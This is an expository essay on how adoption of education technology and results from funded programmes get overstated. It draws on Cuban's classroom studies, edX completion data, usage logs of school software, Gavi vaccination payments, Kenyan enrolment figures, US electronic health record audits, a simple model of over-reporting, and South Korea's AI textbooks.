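Cuban went back to Las Montañas between 2008 and 2011 to study its laptop programme. He surveyed students, watched many lessons and checked teachers' sign-out sheets for laptop carts. In a blog post that Big Education Ape republished as *A Researcher's Dilemma* (2012), he concluded that technology use had increased substantially since 1998–99, though more in some subjects than others. Teachers lectured with slides, and students took notes, filled in digital worksheets and watched video clips.

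Regular use could mean one lesson a week. *How One Science Teacher Integrates Laptops into Lessons* (Big Education Ape, 2010), another of Cuban's posts, describes a biology teacher who had used laptops since her school introduced them in 2002. By 2009 she fetched a cart of them every Wednesday. If her classes met five days a week, her students used laptops in a fifth of their biology lessons.

Teachers and observers disagreed about how much teaching had changed. *The Teacher-Researcher Gap Between Which Classroom Changes Matter* describes Cuban's interviews with teachers across the country who said that computers and whiteboards had significantly changed their teaching. When he watched many of them teach, most used the devices as they had described, but he saw familiar lessons with new equipment. He compared them with a Californian teacher in the 1980s who told a researcher that she had "revolutionized"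 her mathematics teaching. The researcher saw her put students in small groups, as the new curriculum recommended, and then call on individuals for answers from the textbook.

Cuban thought both sides were right, since teachers were counting many small changes and researchers were looking for a fundamental one. The disagreement matters for surveys because teachers in these interviews were fairly reliable about what they used, but much less reliable about whether their teaching had changed as policymakers intended. They may also be less reliable about how often they use a device. In Education Week (2006), Cuban had warned that claims of daily laptop use rested largely on teachers' and students' own reports, and that few researchers had watched enough lessons to check them.

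By 2016 some teachers used technology routinely. Cuban visited 41 teachers in Silicon Valley and reported in *Lessons Learned from Using Technology Devices to Improve Teaching and Schooling* that they used digital tools as easily as paper and pencil. They still set the goals, directed the lesson and checked what students had understood, much as earlier generations of teachers had. Herold (2017), in *Ed-Tech Skeptic Larry Cuban Finds New Perspective*, asked Cuban whether he had become a believer, and he said that he "wouldn't go that far". Inside Higher Ed noted in an article about his book on the visits that he had sought out schools where many teachers used technology, so these teachers were not typical even of Silicon Valley. The visits show that routine use was possible by then, but not how common it was.

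Progress was less obvious in two high schools in the south-eastern United States, which Craig Peck, one of Cuban's two co-researchers in the 1990s, later studied. Students brought their own devices, but the schools still ran on bells, paper tests and rows of seats. Peck and his colleagues called this a "digital disconnect".

Nearly every American school had computers by 1991. In the late 1990s, most of the teachers Cuban studied in Silicon Valley still didn't teach with them, but about ten years later, use at one of the same schools had grown substantially. This evidence suggests that regular use followed acquisition by one to two decades, though the later findings come mainly from a single school. In 1993, Cuban had predicted that use would grow slowly through the decade and fall well short of enthusiasts' hopes.

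The equipment changed over those years too. In 1998 a teacher at Las Montañas had to take the class to a lab to give every student a computer. By 2009 she could wheel a cart of laptops into her own room. Some of the growth in use probably came from schools buying machines that suited ordinary lessons, so the time teachers took to get used to computers doesn't explain the whole delay.

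## Platform records: online courses and school software

Cuban had to sit in classrooms to find out how often teachers used their laptops. When a course runs on a website, the site's logs can show how often people use it. Massive open online courses (MOOCs), university courses that anyone can join online, have produced some of the most detailed logs in education. The software that schools buy for their pupils also produces logs, but the companies that publish figures from them usually have a commercial interest in the results.

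### What people expected of MOOCs

Massive open online courses (MOOCs) first attracted worldwide attention in 2012. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019), in *The MOOC Pivot*, recall that advocates expected them to transform higher education by bringing lectures from the best professors to places with few universities. Daphne Koller, co-founder of the MOOC company Coursera, described its business model as a "blue ocean strategy", which means finding new customers instead of competing for existing ones. These would be people outside higher education, some of whom would pay for certificates.

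For online courses to work, people had to come back and finish them as well as sign up. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente checked whether they did, using records from edX, the platform that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded in 2012. The records covered all 261 courses the two universities had run there up to May 2018, many of them taught several times, with 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people. Other providers' courses may have had different results, but few providers have given researchers similar access to their records.

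### From registration to certificate

Of every 100 people who registered for a typical course, 52 never opened it. Many others left in the first two or three weeks, a pattern that the educational technology blog e-Literate had documented in 2013.

The closest measure of regular activity in the edX data is the share of "explorers", learners who opened at least half of a course's chapters. The average was 26% per course, but it is unclear from the published table whether this is a share of everyone who registered or only of those who opened the course, in which case explorers were about 12% of registrants. In 2017–18, fewer than two in 100 registrations ended in a passing grade, and fewer still in a certificate. Learners spent 48 million hours on the courses, just under four hours per registration.

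Registering is free and takes a minute, so many people sign up to look around. Defenders of MOOCs argue that completion is the wrong measure for them, since someone who wants two lectures on statistics and watches both has got what they came for. This is a fair objection to the overall completion rate, but a survey at the start of each course also included a question about whether learners intended to finish. The table shows the share who passed among people who had at least opened the course.

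| Year | All who opened the course | Those who said they intended to finish | Those who paid for the certificate track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% |

Over the five years, about 15% of the learners who intended to finish did so. They had opened the course and answered a survey, so they were probably more motivated than most. Some may have had good reasons to stop, such as finding the course too easy, and saying on the first day that they intended to finish was not a commitment. These points do little to defend the 2012 forecasts, which depended on people earning qualifications. Roughly half of those who paid finished, but they were probably the most determined learners already.

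To try to raise these rates, researchers from Harvard, MIT, Stanford and other universities tested five cheap interventions, such as surveys that help students plan their study time, on a quarter of a million students in about 250 edX courses, according to the Harvard Gazette's *In intervention study, MOOCs don’t make the grade* (2020). The researchers had expected medium to large effects, but the actual effects were smaller.

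Few learners came back for another course. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38% registered for a course the next year. The figure was 12% for the 1.1 million who joined in 2015–16, the largest intake, and 10% for the next intake, according to the data table (the article's text gives 7%). Browsing explains these figures less easily than it explains low completion, because people who enjoyed browsing one course had good reason to register again. Some people may have wanted only one course. Reich told EdSurge that there are "natural moments to stop taking courses", which makes it hard to build a business on them (EdSurge's *Article in Journal Science Argues MOOC Participation Is Declining As Providers Pivot* (2019)).

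MOOCs mainly reached people in highly developed countries, rather than people without access to universities. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente grouped learners by their country's score on the Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of health, education and living standards. Countries in the top category supplied 56% of registrations and 69% of certificates in 2017–18, while those in the lowest supplied 3% and 1%. Between 2012–13 and the peak in 2015–16, the top category accounted for about 62% of the additional registrations and 75% of the additional certificates. These figures support a weaker claim than the one Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente made, that nearly all the growth in registrations came from the most affluent countries.

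### What the providers turned to

By 2018 the main MOOC companies were selling professional qualifications. Udacity began a partnership with Georgia Tech for an online master's degree in 2013, and in October 2018 edX became the last large provider to announce such degrees. In May 2018 edX had decided to start charging for material that had been free, as Coursera and Udacity already did. *Meet Me in the Middle* (Joyner, 2022) calls the new programmes "MOOC-based" degrees, because they are meant to offer the flexibility and scale of MOOCs but lead to an accredited qualification.

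These degrees were cheap by American standards. An online master's in accounting from Indiana cost $21,000 and an online MBA from Illinois $22,000. Providers saved money through larger classes, more computer marking and less contact with teachers. They now competed with firms such as 2U, which had long run online degrees for universities in return for a share of the fees. Their customers were people who already had a degree and could afford another, far fewer than the millions who had registered for free.

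### Who gained from large enrolment figures

The enrolment figures were accurate, since millions of people did register. But anyone who wanted to make MOOCs look successful could quote registrations and leave out the later steps. Universities could use the figures to show that they were opening their teaching to the world. Platforms could use them to attract more universities, and Coursera and Udacity also had investors, who tend to take a large number of users as a sign that a young internet company will grow. A foundation that paid for free courses could report how many people its money had reached.

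These motives are plausible, but the edX records can't show how much they influenced the announcements. Harvard and MIT had as much to gain from large figures as anyone, yet they gave researchers the data that made those figures look less impressive.

Public funding rules mattered less for MOOCs than for classroom equipment. MOOCs are therefore better evidence for the broad claim that organisations publicise their most flattering count than for the narrower claim that grants lead institutions to inflate their reports.

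### The dosage problem in school software

Pupils don't choose the software their school buys, so browsing can't explain low use of it. American school districts typically buy one licence per pupil for online mathematics and reading programs. Vendors recommend a weekly amount of use, or "dosage", and usually test their products on pupils who reach it.

In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), Laurence Holt, an adviser at the education organisation XQ Institute, pointed out how few pupils use educational software as recommended. He listed studies of four mathematics programs that reported gains of 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations for pupils who did. In the study of Khan Academy's program, those pupils were 4.7% of the total.

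The 4.7% comes from *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, a study by Khan Academy's own researchers, Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill. It covered 181,359 pupils in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) whose schools had adopted the program in 2020–21. The recommended dosage was 30 minutes a week, which fits in one class period. The logs recorded no use by 41% of pupils, less than 15 minutes a week by 45%, 15 to 29 minutes by 9%, and 30 minutes or more by 5%.

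Pupils who use a program a lot may be keener or have more help at home. To allow for this, Grimaldi and colleagues compared pupils' progress in mathematics with their progress in reading, which the program doesn't teach. Heavy users had also done better in reading, which suggests that they differed from other pupils in more than their use of the software. After subtracting this difference, the researchers still found that pupils who reached the recommended dosage gained 0.26 standard deviations more in mathematics than those who used the program for under 15 minutes a week. The method can't remove influences that affect mathematics alone, such as a good mathematics teacher.

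Pupils in the 15-to-29-minute group gained 0.15. Even if the whole gain is real, the average across all 181,359 pupils is under 0.03, about a tenth of the headline figure, assuming pupils below 15 minutes gained nothing.

The pandemic probably isn't the main reason for the low use. In the following school year, 18,009 of 329,957 pupils (5.5%) reached the recommended dosage, according to Khan Academy's *Elevating Math Scores* (2023). Those pupils exceeded their projected growth by 26% to 38%. *MAP Accelerator*, a brochure from NWEA, the testing organisation that offers the program with Khan Academy, describes this result as coming from a study of "over 329K students". The brochure mentions the recommended dosage, but the excerpted claim doesn't include the small share of pupils who reached it.

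Khan Academy's researchers answer that smaller amounts of practice help too. They compared about 100,000 pupils with themselves a year earlier, so fixed traits such as general motivation could not explain the result (Yamkovenko, Weatherholtz and Grimaldi, *New study finds every minute spent on Khan Academy can lead to learning gains*). Pupils who practised for five more hours over the year gained about 0.1 standard deviations more. This is better evidence than a comparison between keen and reluctant pupils, though a pupil's motivation can change from one year to the next. But the average pupil's use rose by only 1.1 hours, which at the estimated rate corresponds to a gain of 0.02 standard deviations.

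Low use seems to depend more on schools than on pupils. Grimaldi and colleagues found that a pupil's teacher, school and district together explained 57% of the variation in use. Some pupils also find the programs hard to use. A researcher told Holt about a seventh-grader who didn't understand the instruction "isolate the variable", so she clicked each answer in turn, which a log would record as time spent on mathematics.

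Retellings have made the 5% figure more general than it was. Holt gave a percentage only for Khan Academy and called use of the other products "similarly low", while Horn's *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (2024) put the share at roughly 5% in each study. The range is wider in Utah, which pays for school software and has outside evaluators study it. In 2015, the share of pupils who met the recommended dosage ran from 2% to 67% depending on the mathematics product, according to a summary for the Utah Legislature. For reading software, the Evaluation and Training Institute's *Utah Early Intervention Reading Software Program Program Evaluation Results* (2022) put the share at 41%, counting anyone who reached 80% of the recommended minutes. The Institute's *Amira EISP Program Evaluation Impact Study* (2023) found that 5% or fewer of the pupils using Amira, a reading product,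 met its recommendations.

### Unused licences

Several companies have counted school software licences that nobody used. *Patterns of Usage from Educational Technology Products across America*, by Stanhope and Rectanus, reported the first of these figures. Both worked for Lea(R)n, a company that sells a system for tracking school software. Lea(R)n updated the figure in *2017 EdTech Usage Trends* (2017), and a further update under the name LearnPlatform appears in Kronk's *27% of Edtech Product Licenses Go Unused* (2019). Glimpse K12 published its own estimate in *Analysis of School Spending Shows that Two-Thirds of Software License Purchases Go Unused* (2019), and BrightBytes published another in a 2018 report.

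| Who produced the figure | What they sell | Sample | Licences never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanhope and Rectanus | Tracking of software use | 49 schools, 2014–15 | 37% |
| Lea(R)n | Tracking of software use | 73 schools, 2014–17 | 35% |
| LearnPlatform, in Kronk | Tracking of software use | About 70,000 pupils, 2019 report | 27% |
| Glimpse K12 | Analysis of school spending | 275 schools, 2017–18 | 67% |
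| BrightBytes | Analysis of software use | 48 districts, 2018 report | 70% (median) |

These companies all sell a remedy for the waste they measured. Their samples also aren't random, and schools that track their software may be more careful than others or may already suspect a problem. The fall from 37% to 27% may reflect a change in the schools and products covered, and the 2017 figure includes data from 2014–15. Stanhope and Rectanus applied their 37% to all $8 billion of American spending on school technology and estimated that nearly $3 billion was wasted, but six products in 49 schools are too few to support that estimate.

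Sources disagree on whether BrightBytes found that 30% of licences were used or unused. The company announced that a median of 30% were used, but EdWeek Market Brief's *Digital Tools Are Everywhere–and Largely Unused–in Many Schools, New Analysis Shows* reported that 30% were never used, and Education Week (2019) repeated this. The company's version fits the announcement's heading, "Most purchased licenses don't get used". Ryan Baker, who analysed the data, also told Sullivan (2018) in *Why Aren’t Schools Using the Apps They Pay For?* that many licences "never really get touched".

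BrightBytes also found that pupils used a median of only 2.4% of licences intensively, meaning for at least ten hours between two tests. That threshold suits a mathematics program meant for weekly practice but, as a reader of EdWeek Market Brief pointed out, is too strict for a video editor that a class needs for one project.

Independent auditors have published fewer usage figures than software companies have. Austin's city auditor found that about $500,000 of the $7.4 million the city spent on three types of office licences in 2020 went on people who never used the software (Austin Monitor's *City faces challenge in managing software licenses* (2020)). That share, about 7%, is far below the companies' estimates for schools, though office staff probably need their software more than pupils need a supplementary reading program. Government bodies have since examined logs of AI textbooks in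 South Korea and of AI assistants in offices. Others could not do so. State auditors found, for example, that New York City's education department has no complete inventory of the software its schools use (Route Fifty's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026)).

### Public money and software purchases

Public money matters more for school software than it did for MOOCs. According to Education Next's *Logged In, Tuned Out*, American districts spent federal relief money on apps "by the dozen" during the pandemic, and one Californian teacher described expensive products that went unused because nobody trained the staff. In Oklahoma, the state supplied a company's software for two grades, and 103 districts and 243 schools then bought more of it for over $13 million. State auditors could not tell whether the districts and schools would have chosen it freely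 or felt obliged to use the same product in other grades (KGOU's *Audit of Hofmeister’s education department finds no wrongdoing but highlights systemic problems* (2026)).

Federal rules for spending on low-performing schools require evidence that a product works in a sample of at least 300 pupils. Holt noted that they don't require information on what share of all the product's users those pupils represent. A vendor can therefore meet the requirement with a product that most pupils ignore.

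Utah requires schools to report how their use of some programmes compares with the recommended amount in order to keep their funding, according to Lea(R)n. The Utah Education Policy Center's *Measuring the Implementation and Impact of Utah’s Early Interactive Software Program (EISP)* (2025) found from vendors' logs that 73% of the state's pupils from kindergarten to third grade used state-funded reading software in 2024–25. That is much higher than in the Khan Academy data, though many pupils fell short of the recommended time, and poorer pupils used the software less. The centre estimated that without the software, the share of third-graders reading at grade level would fall from 49.4% to 45.1%.

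## Do payments inflate reports? Official figures checked against independent surveys

Separating real growth from exaggeration requires a programme that paid for reported numbers and an independent measure of the same thing. School technology programmes rarely have both, but vaccination and school enrolment programmes in poorer countries do, because donors and governments paid per child while household surveys collected much the same information from parents. The American government's payments for electronic health records are closer to school technology, but the independent check on them was weaker.

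### Twenty dollars a child

Gavi, a public–private partnership, began helping the poorest countries vaccinate their children in 2000. One of its early schemes paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having had a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). Clinics counted the doses, and local health offices added up the counts and sent the totals to the ministry. In household surveys, interviewers instead visit a sample of homes and check each child's vaccination card. If there is no card, they ask the child's caregiver, who earns nothing by reporting a vaccination.

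Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, used surveys to estimate DTP3 coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. They found that the gap between official figures and the surveys widened once Gavi started paying a country, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries at once. In the 51 countries that received the payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi paid out $290 million, but at $20 per additional child, the survey figure would have justified about $150 million.

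Most countries overstated the increase, six of them by about fourfold, ten by more than twofold, and 23 by less than that. Only eight understated it. In Mali and Niger, officially reported coverage was almost 100%, while coverage measured by surveys was closer to 50%.

However, official figures were too high before any of this money arrived. When Gavi began, worldwide vaccination coverage was 81% in official figures and 69% in the surveys. By 2006 the figures were 90% and 74%, so the gap had grown from 12 points to 16.

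*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) separates the effect of the payments from that of poor record-keeping by comparing DTP3 with the measles vaccine in African countries. The same health systems reported both, but the $20 payment depended only on DTP3. If record-keeping alone had got worse, official figures for both vaccines should have drifted away from the surveys. After the payments began, the ratio of official to survey coverage rose for DTP3 and stayed the same for measles. *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a summary by the paper's publisher, the Center for Global Development, puts the resulting overestimate of DTP3 coverage at 5% across 41 African countries.

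That sounds far smaller than the near-doubling that Lim and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible, because a modest error in the level of coverage can produce a very large error in its growth. Suppose coverage in a country really rises from 60% to 64%, and the government overstates the new level by 5%. It then reports about 67%, a gain of 7 points instead of 4.

Other evidence points the other way. *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017) matched official figures with 71 national surveys of children due for vaccination between 2009 and 2013. The median gap was 27 points for DTP3 and between 26 and 30 for the four other vaccine doses. The pattern was the same in countries eligible for Gavi's support. The study counted only vaccinations recorded on a card, which probably makes all these gaps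 too wide, and it compared vaccines in one period instead of following each one as the payments came in. It therefore doesn't directly contradict the measles comparison, but it does show that governments substantially overstate coverage even for vaccines that earn them no payments.

*Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a Center for Global Development report that draws on Sandefur and Glassman's work, acknowledges that most of the discrepancies in health data may have causes other than the payments. Clinics sometimes make innocent errors, such as counting the doses they distribute instead of those they give, or vaccinating the same child twice. Officials also divide the doses by the number of infants, which they may have projected from an old census. The payments seem to have added to a problem that already existed.

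### Ethiopia's two sets of figures

From 2015, reports from Ethiopia's health facilities implied that more than 95% of children had received DTP3, but national household surveys found 53% in 2016 and 61% in 2019. Pond, Bekele and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage*, traced this disagreement back twenty years. The two sources nearly agreed in 2006, when a survey put coverage at 66%, and the experts who reconcile such data for the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF decided that Ethiopia's reports were reliable. Official coverage then rose steadily for several years with no survey to check it, and Gavi awarded the country $13.96 million for the increases. The next survey put coverage in 2010 at 36%, compared with an official figure of 86%.

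Pond and colleagues also interviewed 106 immunisation officials. Officials in every region mentioned false reporting and attributed it to the desire for recognition and promotion. Gavi had closed its $20 scheme by 2014, so those payments can't explain the gap in the later figures. Praise from superiors may encourage clinics to inflate their reports, much as grants encourage ministries to do so.

The surveys have problems too. A second, larger survey put Ethiopian coverage in 2011 at 60%, only a year after the 36% estimate. Part of the difference comes from memory. For 595 children in the larger survey, researchers had both the health facility's register and the carer's recollection. The registers recorded a third dose for 78% of these children, while carers recalled one for 47%. These children aren't typical, because a child who was never vaccinated is less likely to appear in a register.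 Still, when carers forget doses, accurate official figures can look inflated. Even the higher survey estimate was 27 points below Ethiopia's official figure of 87% for 2011.

### Real gains behind the inflated ones

Gavi's money also seems to have raised actual vaccination rates, not just reported ones. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) compared 51 countries eligible for Gavi's support with 37 somewhat richer countries that never were, from 1995 to 2016. Vaccination rates in the two groups moved in parallel before 2000. Afterwards, coverage of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine rose 12 percentage points more in the eligible countries. Those estimates rest partly on governments' own reports. Using household surveys alone, the gain was still 8.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 14).

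If both estimates are right, about a third of the apparent gain came from inflated reports, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Measles coverage rose by 8.8 points on the first measure and by 11.2 in the surveys. Checking against household surveys therefore shrank the gain for the vaccine that earned Gavi payments per child, but not for measles, as Sandefur and Glassman's comparison would suggest.

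By contrast, *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2014) found that the aid didn't raise coverage of cheap, existing vaccines because it displaced other immunisation efforts. The study compared countries just above and just below the income limit for support. Jaupart and colleagues reply that there are too few countries near the limit to detect an effect. Both studies measured the effect of everything Gavi did, including supplying vaccines, so neither can isolate how many children got vaccinated because of the $20 payments.

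The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) warned against reading Lim and colleagues' study as a case against paying for results. It proposed better checks and penalties for those who repeatedly inflated their figures. Gavi had moved in that direction by 2014. According to the Center's *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (2014), its new rules required independent checks on official data, two household surveys every five years, and an explanation for any gap above 5%.

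The figures show no clear improvement up to 2017. In 1999 the WHO and UNICEF experts adjusted low-income countries' estimates by less than a point on average, because upward and downward corrections roughly cancelled out. In 2017 they cut those countries' estimates by an average of six points. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* reports this trend but offers no firm explanation. The experts may simply have become stricter.

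### Kenya's missing pupils

Kenya abolished fees in government primary schools in 2003. Parents had paid much of the cost until then, and the government now paid schools a grant for each pupil. The education ministry's figures, which head teachers supply, show a big jump in enrolment that year. Two independent household surveys show no rise, according to the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013). A school that reported more pupils got more money and more teachers.

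Sandefur and Glassman tested whether Kenya was typical, using 46 surveys in 21 African countries. On average, official records showed enrolment growing by 3.1 points more than the surveys did, whereas outside Africa official figures were slightly lower than survey figures. They then compared countries before and after they abolished school fees, using countries that still charged them as a control. Official enrolment exceeded survey enrolment by 2.4 points before abolition, and the gap grew by about 10 points afterwards.

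Free schooling ought to bring in more children, so the flat survey figures need explaining too. In *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues found that poorer pupils did enter the free schools, but their arrival helped drive better-off pupils into private ones. Some private schools don't report their pupils, so that shift should have lowered the official figure, which makes the jump the ministry reported harder to defend.

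A school register can grow without any false entries, much as registrations for online courses did. Parents can register a child who then seldom attends, or register the same child at two schools, and free schooling makes both easier. But the per-pupil grant gave head teachers a good reason not to remove children who had stopped coming. There is strong evidence that the change in funding widened the gap, and much weaker evidence on how many head teachers lied.

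Sandefur and Glassman concluded that inflated figures reach the public in two ways. Governments mislead donors, as with the vaccination payments, and schools mislead governments, as in Kenya. The Kenyan ministry was itself deceived, so it could have planned teachers and textbooks for pupils who weren't there. The two can also combine. The Ethiopian officials described health workers competing to look good, and the ministry then sent the totals abroad. A donor who sees only the final figure can't tell where it was inflated.

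### Paying doctors to use computers

In 2009 the United States set aside about $27 billion to get hospitals and doctors to replace paper with electronic health records. Unlike the subsidies for school internet and whiteboards, these payments required use as well as purchase. Doctors had to show "meaningful use" of certified software over at least 90 days in the first year and the full year from then on. They could meet some measures with a single action, but for others they had to complete a task in the system for a set percentage of their patients. From 2015, doctors who fell short lost part of their fees from Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme that made the payments.

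Hospitals adopted electronic health records faster once the HITECH program paid them to. Adler-Milstein and Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for the payments with 851 that weren't, from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that the yearly rise in adoption went from 3.2% to 14.2% among eligible hospitals and from 0.1% to 3.3% among the others. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves an effect of nearly 8 percentage points a year.

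These figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey (2017), which hospitals answered themselves. The association didn't pay for favorable answers, so its survey is a better source than the claims hospitals sent to the government. It is less independent than a household survey, though, because the respondents worked for the hospitals that had claimed the money. The ineligible hospitals also differed in kind and might have adopted records more slowly even if they had been eligible.

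The inspector general of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) checked doctors' claims directly in *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017). The audit covered $6.1 billion that Medicare had paid to 250,470 doctors, dentists and other professionals between May 2011 and June 2014. These professionals had entered their own figures online, and officials had done only minimal checks on the supporting documents. The auditors asked 100 randomly chosen recipients for evidence, and 14 failed. From this sample, the auditors estimated that $729 million, or 12% of the money, had gone to people who didn't meet the terms.

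Twelve of the fourteen doctors who failed couldn't produce adequate records to support their claims, though they may still have used the software. Of the other two, one had reported the wrong period and one had used the software too little. With a sample of 100, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 22%.

A later audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General covered $10.8 billion in payments to hospitals and found errors in 50 of 99 sampled payments, but they amounted to less than 1% of the total. The errors came from calculating how much each hospital was due.

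Even on the worst reading of the doctors' audit, most of the money went to people who could document their use, but nearly half of the additional children that governments reported to Gavi didn't appear in surveys. The American scheme may have attracted less false reporting because auditors could demand records and officials could reclaim money from a named doctor. This is a guess, because the two programmes differed in almost every other way.

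### A small model of reporting

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a ministry pays a school p for each percentage point of teachers that the school reports as using a new tool. The true share is u and the reported share is r. Auditors catch an overclaim with probability q and fine the school f for each overclaimed point, so the school expects to lose qf on each one.

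Exaggerating also has a cost that grows faster than the exaggeration, because a small overclaim is easy to explain away and a large one needs forged paperwork and quiet colleagues. This cost is (c/2)(r − u)². Real use is costly too, since the keenest teachers come first and the rest need training and persuasion. That cost is (k/2)u². The school chooses r and u to make this as large as possible:

p·r − qf·(r − u) − (c/2)(r − u)² − (k/2)u²

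With real use held fixed, reporting one more point earns the school p, costs it qf in expected fines, and adds c(r − u) to its cost of exaggerating. The school raises its report until the payment equals the two costs combined, so r − u = (p − qf)/c. If the expected fine is at least as large as the payment, the school reports honestly.

If the school adds one point of real use and keeps its overclaim fixed, its report also rises by one point. That earns the school p, and the extra use costs it ku. The school therefore sets u = p/k, which doesn't depend on the fine.

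With c = k = 5, the model gives these figures:

| Payment per point (p) | Expected fine (qf) | Real use (u) | Overclaim (r − u) | Reported use (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 20% | 14 points | 34% |
| 200 | 30 | 40% | 34 points | 74% |
| 200 | 130 | 40% | 14 points | 54% |
| 200 | 200 | 40% | 0 points | 40% |

Doubling the payment doubles real use from 20% to 40%, while reported use rises from 34% to 74%. A ministry that trusted the reports would see a gain of 40 points, twice the real one. The extra money still raises real use by 20 points, so the inflated reports don't mean it was wasted.

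Stricter audits reduce over-reporting without changing actual use. If the ministry pays 200 and raises the expected fine from 30 to 200, reported use drops from 74% to 40% even though no teacher has stopped using the tool. On a chart, this would look like a collapse in adoption.

The real share of any reported increase is c/(c + k). In Lim and colleagues' figures, 7.4 million of the 13.9 million additional children reported as vaccinated, or 53%, had actually been vaccinated. If the payments caused the whole increase, this share implies that faking a vaccination was slightly harder for a government than providing one. But some of those children would have been vaccinated without the payments, so the real share of the increase caused by the payments was probably lower, and faking was probably easier than this estimate implies.

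In the model, reports are inflated only when there is money to gain, but official vaccination figures were too high before Gavi paid anybody. The payment p can be taken to include praise and promotion, which fits the Ethiopian interviews. Fines in the model also fall only on false claims, whereas most of those who failed the American audit lacked paperwork. If honest users expect to lose money for that reason, an audit makes real use less rewarding too.

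A recent experiment goes against the model more directly. Khan and Mustafi (2026), in *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data*, studied health workers who report their own household visits every week. About 36% of the reported visits never happened, and the false share rose from around one in ten on Monday to two-thirds on Saturday, as the deadline approached. A flat payment per visit cut the late-week share of false reports from 56% to 42%, and each worker invented one or two fewer visits a week. The model predicts that paying for each reported visit would increase the number of false ones.

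A possible reason is that the workers were already trying to reach an expected total. Without the payment, they left the work until late and invented visits to cover the shortfall. The payment gave them a reason to make the visits. Where a target already exists, paying for results may replace false reports with real work. I expect the model to do better where payment is the main reason to report a high number, as it was for Kenyan schools.

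### Four ways for a figure to mislead

"Inflated" covers several different things, and they need different checks.

| Form of inflation | What the institution does | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | Reports something that did not happen | Health workers' invented visits | Independent surveys, or the records behind the claim |
| Stretched definition | Counts something easier than what readers have in mind | Doses distributed counted as doses given | The same question asked with a strict definition |
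| Idle purchase | Buys the technology, reports it correctly and leaves it unused | School software licences that nobody opens | Usage logs |
| Token use | Uses the technology just enough to meet a threshold | A doctor performing a required action once | Logs that show how much people use it beyond the threshold |

An independent survey of the same thing exposes false reports and, usually, stretched definitions. It won't expose idle purchases or token use, because the school did buy the licences and the doctor did perform the action.

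What a funder pays for influences how reports are inflated. Payment per head encourages false reports and stretched definitions, as in Kenya. Subsidies for equipment, such as those for internet connections in American schools, encourage purchases that go unused. The pressure that grants allegedly put on South Korean schools to take up AI textbooks would have the same effect. Payment for reaching a threshold encourages token use. The American rules made this possible because a single action could satisfy some measures, although the auditors weren't looking for token use.

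A ministry that pays for unused licences may decide to pay schools for logged use. This would probably increase real use, as the model suggests, but it would probably also lead some classes to log in just to reach the required minutes. Those classes are hard to identify from the logs, so someone would still have to ask the teachers, who don't usually receive the money.

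## An audit of access logs: South Korea's AI textbooks

In 2025 South Korean government auditors could compare an official adoption rate for AI textbooks in schools with logs of who had opened them. Publishers designed the digital textbooks, which covered mathematics, English and computing, to analyse students' answers, give each student work at a suitable level and report progress to the teacher. According to the news site Rest of World, the government spent more than 1.2 trillion won ($850 million) on the programme, including equipment and teacher training, and publishers invested about 800 billion won.

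### From compulsory textbook to optional material

The education ministry announced in January 2023 that it would introduce the textbooks in 2025. It made that decision in seven internal meetings, and Asia Business Daily reported that the auditors found it never asked students, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce them. In October 2023 it told publishers that every school would have to adopt the textbooks. In November 2024 it approved 76 titles and instructed schools to choose one printed textbook and one AI textbook for each subject.

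By then the textbooks had become a partisan issue. President Yoon Suk Yeol had championed them, and the opposition passed a bill to remove their legal status as textbooks, but the acting president vetoed it. In January 2025 the ministry ended the requirement to use them and let each school decide for that year. The textbooks reached classrooms in March, in grades three and four of elementary school and the first year of middle and high school. Yoon lost office in April after his attempt to impose martial law, and his successor, Lee Jae-myung, had promised to drop the policy.

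On 4 August 2025 parliament passed a law that limits the word "textbook" to printed books and e-books and classes AI textbooks as "educational material", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to Educational Materials as National Assembly Passes Bill* (2025). The law also removed the legal basis for government help with subscription fees of 52,500 to 90,500 won a year. The head of one publisher predicted that at most about 3% of schools would keep using the AI textbooks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'*.

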